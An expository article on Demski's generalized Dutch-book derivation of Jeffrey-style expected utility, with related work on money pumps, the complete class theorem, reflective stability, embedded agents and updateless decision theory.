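Demski's theorem allows "A or B" to tie with A, but the rules of the game seem to exclude this too. If the agent values both A and "A or B" at $10, the bookie can break the tie and move the agent from A to "A or B" for free. The agent then ends up with either A, worth $10, or B, worth $6, so it can lose $4 and can't gain. This brings the result closer to Bolker's axiom, which also forbids the tie.

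With a complete and transitive ranking, Demski can give every prospect a numerical value. The value is roughly the sum of money that the agent considers equally good, measured from a baseline of a tautology with no money and no bets. Where no sum matches, Demski uses a surreal number. The surreal numbers are a very large system of nonstandard numbers, each defined by which numbers lie below it and which lie above. One prospect gets a higher value than another exactly when the agent prefers it. But the values are far from unique, since they depend on the arbitrary order in which one assigns them.

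### The probability laws

Demski defines the probability of A as the value of a bet that pays $1 if A is true. This makes true by definition the link between belief and betting that, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the usual Dutch book argument has to assume. There is a generalized Dutch book against any agent whose prices break one of four laws:

- Non-negativity: if a bet on A had a negative value, the agent would pay to get rid of something that can't cost it anything.
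- Normalization: if a bet on a tautology were worth less than $1, the agent would sell a certain dollar for less than a dollar. If it were worth more, the agent would overpay for one.
- Finite additivity: for incompatible A and B, a bet on "A or B" pays exactly what separate bets on A and on B pay together. If the agent priced them differently, the bookie could charge it for swapping one for the other.
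- Non-dogmatism: everything that isn't contradictory has a probability above zero. If a possible A had probability zero, the agent would give up a $1 bet on A for nothing. It would lose $1 if A turned out true and gain nothing otherwise.

The last law isn't part of standard probability theory, and it depends on counting a possible loss with no possible gain as a Dutch book. *The Dutch Book Argument for Regularity* (2018) proves more generally that an agent is open to such a Dutch book if its degrees of confidence can't be extended to a probability function that gives every possibility a positive probability.

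Non-dogmatism also makes infinitely small probabilities hard to avoid. For the dart that lands at random on a line, no positive real number is small enough to be the probability of each point.

Finally, Demski shows that the price of a bet is proportional to its stake, so a bet that pays $m if A is true is worth m × P(A). The proof works only if the agent can hold fractions of a bet.

### The expected utility rule

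What remains is to connect probabilities with the values of propositions. For incompatible A and B, Demski's rule is

U(A or B) = [P(A)U(A) + P(B)U(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

This is Jeffrey's formula for two cases. If A is worth $10 and has probability 0.25, and B is worth $6 and has probability 0.5, then "A or B" should be worth (2.5 + 3)/0.75, or about $7.33. Averaging alone would allow anything between $6 and $10.

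The proof in *Generalizing Foundations of Decision Theory II* does not work. Suppose the agent values "A or B" at $7, which is too low. Demski gives it two debts, about $10 if A is true and about $6 if B is true. The agent would pay up to 25 cents to owe $7 in either case instead. If A is true, it then pays $7.25 instead of about $10 and is about $2.75 better off, so Demski is wrong to conclude that the trade leaves it worse off in every outcome. The trade exchanges one set of bets for another, and the agent already prices bets by the laws of probability, so no such exchange can be a generalized Dutch book.

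The bookie can succeed only if the agent trades the propositions themselves. Suppose an agent values A at $10, B at $6, and "A or B" at $9. Given "A or B", the probability of A is 0.25/0.75, or 1/3, and that of B is 2/3. The bookie starts the agent with B and offers to swap it for "A or B" for a $2 fee, along with side bets on which the agent pays $2.67 if A is true and receives $1.33 if B is. These bets are fair, so the agent values the package at $9 − $2 = $7 and accepts. It ends up with $10 − $2.67 − $2 = $5.33 if A is true and $6 + $1.33 − $2 = $5.33 if B is true, both less than the $6 it would have had by keeping B.

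Before the fee, the side bets make both outcomes worth $7.33, so with a suitable fee the bookie can exploit any valuation above that. If the valuation is too low, the bookie reverses the trade. For example, if the agent values "A or B" at $7, the bookie starts it with "A or B" and the same side bets, then offers B plus $1.20 in exchange. The agent accepts and ends with $7.20, when it could have had $7.33 for certain.

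This illustration prices the side bets by probability given "A or B". Demski defined probabilities by the prices of bets held together with a tautology, and does not show that the two kinds of price fit together. However, the same argument works with a tautology in place of "A or B". Let C be "neither A nor B", which has probability 0.25. The tautology "A or B or C" has value 0 by definition. If the bookie tests for all three cases, their average value has to be 0. If the bookie tests only whether "A or B" is true, the average of "A or B" and C has to be 0 too. So

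0.25 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 + 0.25 × U(C) = 0.75 × U(A or B) + 0.25 × U(C)

The terms for C cancel, and U(A or B) is again $7.33. Demski's theorem therefore seems to be true, at least when each proposition has an exact monetary value.

Conversely, an agent whose preferences over propositions fit the rule can avoid every generalized Dutch book. It values a prospect by adding the money and the expected payout of the bets to the utility of the proposition, and it refuses any trade that lowers this total. Every outcome has a positive probability, so if a bookie's trades left the agent worse off in some outcome and better off in none, they would together lower the total. The agent would therefore refuse at least one of them.

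This proof also needs a small correction. Demski's formula prices a bet on B at P(B), whatever proposition the agent holds, but it should use the probability of B given that proposition. Otherwise, an agent that holds "it will rain" and assigns rain a probability of 0.5 would sell a bet on rain for 60 cents, although the bet is certain to pay $1.

With these repairs, Demski has a version of Jeffrey's theory that doesn't need Bolker's rich set of propositions or the Impartiality axiom. Demski called it "the nicest justification of evidential decision theory that I know of" (theories like Jeffrey's are usually called "evidential"). But it departs from the classical theory only in allowing probabilities and utilities to be nonstandard numbers. Demski had expected something more general and conceded that the result gave some support to Garrabrant's doubts about the project.

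The closest earlier result that Demski knew of was Stuart Armstrong's *Money pumping*, which deals with lotteries. A strong money pump returns the agent to where it started, so the trader can repeat it, while a weak one returns the agent only to where it would have been without trading, because some lotteries have paid out in the meantime. For agents with complete preferences, Armstrong links immunity to strong pumps with Transitivity, and immunity to weak pumps with a form of Independence, which says that one mixture can be better than another only if at least one of its parts is better. Neither result needs Continuity, but both take the lotteries' probabilities as given, so they don't resolve the circularity that Demski started from.

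### How much depends on the rules

Demski worried most about the long list of assumptions about money, some of which he had changed while writing to make the proofs work. The assumptions matter because, before the bookie makes any offer, they already rule out the cautious agent described earlier, which never pays more than 50 cents for a $1 bet and never sells one. In Demski's game, the value of a bet doesn't depend on what else the agent holds, so an agent that would buy a bet for anything up to 50 cents must also be willing to issue one for 51.

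The assumptions about money also exclude anyone who is risk-averse about it in the ordinary way. Demski replies that the money is imaginary, so the assumptions can't be false, and that what matters is whether the thought experiment is convincing. A skeptic about expected utility could reasonably say it isn't convincing, since adding up the values of separate bets is a large part of what the skeptic doubts.

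Demski suggested that real money might make good behavior "contagious." If an agent cares about one thing more or less independently of everything else, a bookie can use that thing to argue that the agent's other preferences should be orderly too. But *Is there a dynamic argument for expected utility maximisation?* points out that a money pump has to return the agent to the same outcome, and an outcome has to include everything the agent cares about. If the agent cares about fairness or integrity, the outcome may include how the agent reached it, in which case the agent can't return to it. The article instead considers an agent that cares only about money, and argues that expected utility is probably the simplest general rule that gives this agent the right answers.

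Another problem is that Demski's agent sees only the current offer, so it can't plan around a money pump as the agent in the argument for Independence could. Yair Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, also discusses a reply that needs only memory, since someone who has already paid for two trades may notice what is going on and refuse the third. Demski cites Levy and agrees there is a strong case that the rules keep the agent from understanding the game it is playing.

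Foresight does not always help, though. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson describes an "upfront" pump against an agent that strictly prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. It starts with A and knows that it will get up to three offers, ending as soon as it accepts one:

1. Pay a small fee and keep A.
2. Swap A for B.
3. Swap A for C.

The agent reasons backward from the third offer. It would accept that offer, so refusing the second means getting C. It prefers B to C, so it would accept the second, and refusing the first means getting B. It prefers A to B even after the fee, so it accepts the first offer and pays for A, which it could have kept for free by refusing every offer. This suggests that at least the case against circular strict preferences could still hold in a game with better-informed agents, although Demski's proofs would have to change.

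Levy's main argument challenges Demski's first theorem, that choices from larger sets must match choices between pairs. In an example from the philosopher John Broome, Maurice prefers Rome to mountaineering in the Alps and prefers staying home to Rome. But he prefers mountaineering to staying home, because turning down the mountains to stay home would seem cowardly. Offered all three, he can happily choose Rome, which seems cultured. So his choices between pairs don't determine what he should choose from all three.

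The circle disappears if "home instead of Rome" and "home instead of the Alps" count as different options. But Levy and Gustafsson both note that if there is no limit to such distinctions, no preferences will ever count as circular. Gustafsson would allow a distinction only when it is rational to care about it. Maurice can't be defended this way in Demski's game, because staying home is the same proposition there whatever else he could have done.

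The economist John Quiggin used a different rule for repeated offers, which Demski described in a comment on the second post. Demski's game requires the bookie to keep only the agent's current prospect available, while Quiggin's version keeps every earlier offer open. This stops the money pump for Transitivity, because an agent that has moved from A to B to C can return to A for free and so will never pay to do it.

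Quiggin was working on regret theory, in which people judge an option by comparing it with what they could have had instead. Loomes and Sugden, in *Some implications of a more general form of regret theory*, had also shown that people with circular preferences between pairs of options need not be vulnerable to a money pump that bankrupts them. Under Quiggin's rule, an agent can use different utility functions for different sets of options, as long as it uses the same one whenever the "best achievable outcome" is the same. So one change to the bookie's rules leads to a significantly different decision theory, as Demski had feared. Demski wrote that Quiggin's theory was closer to the kind of generalization he had originally hoped for, although it takes probabilities for granted.

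## Whether the argument reaches real decisions and embedded agents

In *Complete Class*, Demski still thinks the derivation in the second post works, but no longer finds it satisfying, because all the agent's losses happen in hypothetical games about money. If an agent will never meet a bookie who could exploit its preferences, these imagined losses give it no practical reason to choose differently. Like many philosophers, Demski thinks the Dutch book argument illustrates inconsistent beliefs and isn't a warning about real losses.

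Money pumps sometimes have a real counterpart. Someone who prefers strawberry ice cream to chocolate, chocolate to vanilla, and vanilla to strawberry could keep changing their mind and never get any ice cream, at least until they notice the cycle.

### The complete class theorem

Demski's replacement is the complete class theorem, a result from statistics about a decision the agent actually faces. The agent doesn't know which of several worlds it is in, but it knows how good each option would be in each world. One option dominates another if it is at least as good in every world and better in at least one. An option is admissible if no other available option dominates it. By the theorem, every admissible option has the highest expected utility for some prior (an assignment of probabilities to the worlds).

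Suppose there are two worlds and three options. A is worth 2 in both worlds, B is worth 1 in the first and 10 in the second, and C is worth 10 in the first and 1 in the second. No one who maximizes expected utility would choose A. B is better than A unless the first world has a probability of at least 8/9, and then C is better than A. But neither B nor C dominates A, since each is worse than A in one world. A coin flip between B and C does dominate A, since it is worth 5.5 on average in each world.

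We can see where the prior comes from by plotting each option as a point, with its value in the first world on the horizontal axis and its value in the second on the vertical axis. The agent can mix options in any proportion, so the points it can reach fill a triangle with corners at A, B and C. The point (5.5, 5.5) is admissible because the triangle contains no better point, which would lie above it, to its right, or both. A straight line can always separate two regions that don't overlap and have no dents, so one separates the triangle from the better points. Here it is the line through B and C, where the two values add up to 11. This line gives the worlds equal weight, so the prior is 1/2 for each. With more worlds, a hyperplane replaces the line, and its slope gives the probabilities in the same way.

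However, the mixtures already involve probabilities. In the first world, the coin flip yields either 1 or 10, and the agent has to prefer that to a certain 2. It will if it values coin flips at the average of their prizes, which is the expected utility rule. Demski suggests treating the coin as part of the world, and sketches how Independence would then follow from admissibility and how one could drop Continuity. But the sketch still requires the agent to have orderly preferences about coins. The theorem therefore seems to extend expected utility from coins to uncertain worlds rather than derive it from nothing. The theorem does answer Demski's complaint about imaginary bets, because an agent that chooses A passes up something better in the decision it really faces.

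Demski first stated the theorem for non-dogmatic priors, which give every world a probability above zero. A commenter found a counterexample in which someone states a probability that a coin will land heads and is penalized by the square of their error. Always answering 0 is admissible, because any other answer does worse if the coin lands tails, but only someone certain of tails would find it best. Demski agreed and changed the theorem to allow priors that contain zeros. He suspected that the original version holds if there are finitely many actions, and it does, because the region of reachable points then has flat sides. With zeros allowed, the theorem holds in only one direction, because a dominated option can be optimal under a prior that gives some world zero probability. The option's result in that world doesn't affect its expected value.

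Another commenter questioned what the theorem implies about how agents decide. The proof also works if the worlds are replaced by people, with each number showing how good an option is for one person. Any choice that no alternative dominates then maximizes some weighted sum of people's utilities, which is close to a theorem that John Harsanyi used to argue for utilitarianism. But suppose two people choose between B, C and their mixtures by Nash bargaining, which maximizes the product of what each gains compared with having no deal. If having no deal is worth 0 to both, they settle on (5.5, 5.5). This result maximizes the equally weighted sum of their utilities, but so do B, C and every other mixture, because each adds up to 11. The weights therefore don't explain how the two people reached (5.5, 5.5).

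The commenter thought the same criticism applied to expected utility, since an agent's choices can fit a prior the agent didn't use to make them. Demski basically agreed and wanted to know what theory of individual choice would correspond to bargaining.

### Choosing a successor

*Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers*, published in April 2026, presents a theorem that doesn't rely on money or dominance. It criticizes money-pump arguments for wrongly assuming that every agent wants money, and the complete class theorem for assuming a utility function from the start. The new argument is instead based on whether an agent would choose a successor that behaves as it does. In *Reflective stability*, Yudkowsky calls an agent reflectively stable in some respect if it would only build successors that think similarly in that respect. An agent that accepts any option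 with enough expected utility isn't reflectively stable in this sense, because it may accept building a maximizer.

The theorem has two assumptions:

- Consequentialism: the agent's choice depends only on the ordered list of lotteries it faces, one for each action. The choice can be random or silly, such as always taking the first action.
- Reflective stability: the agent chooses a successor before it knows which situation the successor will face. If some candidate would produce the same chances as the agent in every situation, the agent must choose that candidate or get the same overall chances another way.

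For example, suppose a parent has one treat for two children, Ann and Ben, and always flips a coin to decide who gets it. The parent is choosing between two babysitters, who will face one of two equally likely situations.

1. In both situations, the babysitter decides who gets the treat. The first babysitter always flips a coin. The second flips a coin in one situation and gives the treat to Ben in the other. Ann's overall chance is 50% with the first babysitter and 25% with the second. The first behaves like the parent, so the parent must choose the first.
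2. In one situation the babysitter decides, and in the other Ben gets the treat whatever the babysitter does. When they have a choice, the first babysitter gives the treat to Ann and the second flips a coin. Ann's chance is again 50% with the first and 25% with the second. But now the second behaves like the parent, so the parent must choose the second.

The lotteries are the same in both cases and come in the same order, so a parent who satisfies the first assumption must choose the same way in both. The coin-flipping parent therefore can't satisfy both assumptions. The proof generalizes this construction and then uses a separating hyperplane to find the agent's utilities.

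A parent who wants Ann and Ben to have equal chances overall might reasonably reject these assumptions. In the second case, the parent would want the babysitter who gives Ann the treat, to make up for the situation in which Ben gets it anyway. That babysitter takes account of a situation that didn't happen. Updatelessness involves this kind of reasoning, but the first assumption requires the agent to consider only the lotteries it now faces.

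The agents in the theorem maximize expected utility, but they break ties with a second utility function, then a third, and so on, until only one lottery remains. With four possible outcomes, an agent may need three utility functions. These agents can violate Continuity, which fits Demski's view that Continuity is only structural.

The theorem also takes probabilities as given, so it doesn't resolve the circularity that Demski started from, and it covers only finitely many outcomes. It also assumes that any action can lead to any lottery. If "having climbed the mountain" is an outcome, there must be a situation in which staying home leads to it, much like the impossible acts in Savage's theory. The article concedes that people seldom choose successors, but suggests that choosing a plan may be similar, since the plan determines how one will respond to later evidence. The comparison is loose,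 because thinking also improves an agent's predictions, and real agents have to work out the lotteries for themselves.

### Garrabrant's objection

In the comments on Demski's first post, Garrabrant objected that even a perfect derivation of expected utility might not help with embedded agents, which are part of the world they reason about. He divided decision theory into expected utility theory, which he thought was already well understood, and "naturalized" decision theory, which deals with embedded agents and was much harder. Relaxing the Dutch book had helped with logical uncertainty because logical uncertainty is, in a way, probability theory for reasoners with limited computing power, but naturalized decision theory isn't just expected utility theory with that limit added. If Demski's project succeeded, it might produce agents with preferences about worlds that contain them, but Garrabrant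 thought existing expected utility theory, combined with logical induction, could already come close to that.

He also doubted that thinking about Dutch books had led to the invention of logical induction, though he put little weight on this point. Demski replied that an explanation can be useful even if it comes after the discovery, and gave the example of max-margin classifiers, a machine learning method that separates categories by as wide a gap as possible. As Demski remembered it, the theory that explained why they worked then helped researchers develop other algorithms.

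Their main disagreement was about how well anyone understood expected utility. Demski thought its foundations were weaker than they looked, and that a single argument for both probabilities and utilities might lead to a more general theory. Demski didn't expect to solve naturalized decision theory, but hoped for a theory of choice under logical uncertainty that stays consistent over time, without someone having to decide in advance how long the agent should run its logical inductor. Demski conceded that the second post didn't get that far.

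Another commenter defended the project on the grounds that arguments like VNM's assume unlimited computation and a view of the world from outside, so they may not apply to embedded agents at all. Reexamining them could help find the right concepts for such agents.

Better axioms for preferences wouldn't solve one of the hardest open problems for embedded agents, which is how to compare their options. An embedded agent's choice is the output of a computation, so comparing its options means asking what would happen if the computation had a different output. If a program returns "left", supposing that it returns "right" contradicts a mathematical truth. Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed in 2017, requires answers to such questions. jessicata (2026) argues in *A cat-belling problem for FDT* that the questions aren't well posed and that the theory therefore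 can't be made precise.

### Beliefs about one's own acts

The choice of axioms can still make embedded agents easier to describe. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* proposes two requirements for a theory that treats the agent as part of the physical world:

- Richness: the theory includes every proposition that the agent can meaningfully consider, including propositions about itself.
- Austerity: the theory doesn't make the agent rank things it thinks are impossible.

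Savage's theory fails in two ways. Its acts aren't propositions, so the agent can't be, say, 80% confident that it will take an umbrella, and it makes the agent rank impossible acts. The Jeffrey–Bolker framework lets the agent have beliefs about its acts and leave whatever it thinks is impossible out of its ranking. The framework doesn't commit the agent to evidential decision theory, because one can add a causal rule that evaluates an act by what it causes and ignores what it is merely evidence for.

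A commenter replied that Savage's theory can satisfy richness if one stretches the meanings of "state", "action" and "consequence", and that Jeffrey–Bolker requires more elaborate judgments from the agent. Bolker's axioms also fit austerity less well than the article suggests, since no finite agent can consider all the propositions they require. Demski's derivation has an advantage here because it requires far fewer propositions.

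Another commenter pointed out that events with probability zero can still happen, as the dart example illustrates. Bolker's framework avoids this problem by having propositions only about ranges, so an agent that can think about an exact point would violate richness. Infinitely small probabilities, which Demski's theory allows, would let the agent have propositions about exact points.

Austerity also makes it hard to reason about what might have been. Suppose someone chooses one of two rooms and then learns that the other contained $100. The article's defenders interpret "I should have chosen the other room" as a lesson for similar future choices. A commenter asked about counterfactual mugging, a thought experiment in which a reliable predictor flips a coin. On heads, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicted that the agent would hand over $100 on tails. The coin lands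 tails, and the predictor asks for the $100. An updateless agent pays, because it would have wanted to commit to paying before the flip. An agent that has dropped heads from its set of possibilities has no obvious reason to pay. At best, it might learn to make such commitments before future flips. So the framework that emerged from Demski's derivation doesn't by itself support the updatelessness he hoped for.

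Another objection was that the sentence "the money is in envelope 1 today" shouldn't count as a proposition with a probability. In the commenter's example, an agent chooses between two envelopes each day for a week and forgets each choice afterward. After the first day, the money is always in the envelope that the agent didn't choose the day before, so an agent that always chooses the same envelope can win only on the first day. The commenter argued that no level of confidence in the sentence would guide the agent well. The article's defenders replied that "today" needs a precise definition, and that the framework describes whatever beliefs the agent has, good or bad. But a confidence of 50% does work if the agent chooses at random each day, because the money is then equally likely to be in either envelope. The difficulty arises because the agent's choices affect what it should believe, which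 is common for embedded agents.

### Demski's later work

Demski used the Jeffrey–Bolker framework again in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), which argues against the common view that a world is a complete physical description of the universe and a utility function is something a program could compute from that description. Demski's counterexample is an agent that gets 10 units of utility if it ever presses a button and −10 if it never does. A program that reads the world's history day by day can return 10 once it finds a press, but it can never return −10, because a press might still come later.

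In Jeffrey's framework, the agent doesn't have to evaluate whole worlds. If it is 90% confident that it will eventually press the button, its situation is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8. Pressing the button now is worth 10, so the agent presses it.

This approach also makes Bolker's richness axiom more appealing, though Demski had classified it as structural. Under the axiom, every proposition divides into narrower ones, so none describes a world completely. That suits an agent inside the world, which never sees all of it.

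Demski preferred to replace Bolker's axioms with logical induction. This again relies on hypothetical bets, which *Complete Class* had rejected as a reason to change real decisions. Under logical induction, an agent that gains by waiting can also put off pressing a button forever, while always expecting to press it later. Demski counted this as a possible alignment problem.

A reviewer agreed that defining preferences in terms of fundamental physics is a problem, since an agent's understanding of physics may change. But the reviewer thought Demski had only hinted at a solution, without specifying what language the propositions are in or how evidence changes their desirability. The reviewer also doubted that anyone needs utility functions that no program can compute.

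In *Geometric UDT* (2025), Demski returned to bargaining. Under updateless decision theory (UDT), an agent picks a policy before seeing any evidence. Suppose an AI system's designers think people value either rainbows or puppies, with equal probability, and the system will soon find out which. Filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if people value puppies. In this case a system using UDT acts on the evidence, because making whatever people turn out to value has an expected utility of 95, while always making rainbows has 50.

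The result changes if people's true values also apply to what the system would have done in the other case. Always making rainbows is then worth 200 if people value rainbows and 0 if they value puppies, so its expected utility is 100. Acting on the evidence still has an expected utility of 95, so UDT makes rainbows even after learning that people value puppies.

Demski's solution is to treat the two hypotheses as parties in a Nash bargain. If they can't agree, the system acts on the evidence, as an ordinary agent would. Otherwise it chooses the policy that maximizes the product of their gains over this fallback. In this example, neither can gain except at the other's expense, so the system acts on the evidence. Both could gain if, for instance, puppies were easier to make in the world where people value rainbows, and rainbows easier to make in the other.

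The complete class theorem implies that the resulting policy still maximizes expected utility for some prior, but not necessarily the agent's own. In the puppy example, the policy maximizes expected utility under a prior of 9/19 for rainbows and 10/19 for puppies. But always making rainbows and always making puppies are equally good under that prior, so the prior doesn't explain the choice. Demski's proposal now includes the earlier objection that being describable as a maximizer is different from deciding like one.

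The method works badly if two hypotheses are exact opposites, so that any policy that does better under one does worse under the other. A policy that does worse under no hypothesis then has zero gain under both, which makes the product of the gains zero even if the policy does better under every other hypothesis. If every hypothesis has an exact opposite, no policy can do better under one without doing worse under another, and Demski suggests that a different standard may be necessary.

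A commenter thought that always making rainbows was the right answer in the puppy example, since rainbows are easier to make and both hypotheses give the two worlds equal weight. Demski replied that the goal is to satisfy people's true values, whichever they are, and that bargaining serves those values better. But if people truly value rainbows, always making them is worth 200, while bargaining yields 100. Bargaining does guarantee that no hypothesis fares worse than it would with an agent that acts on the evidence. In this example, that guarantee lowers expected utility by 5 units.
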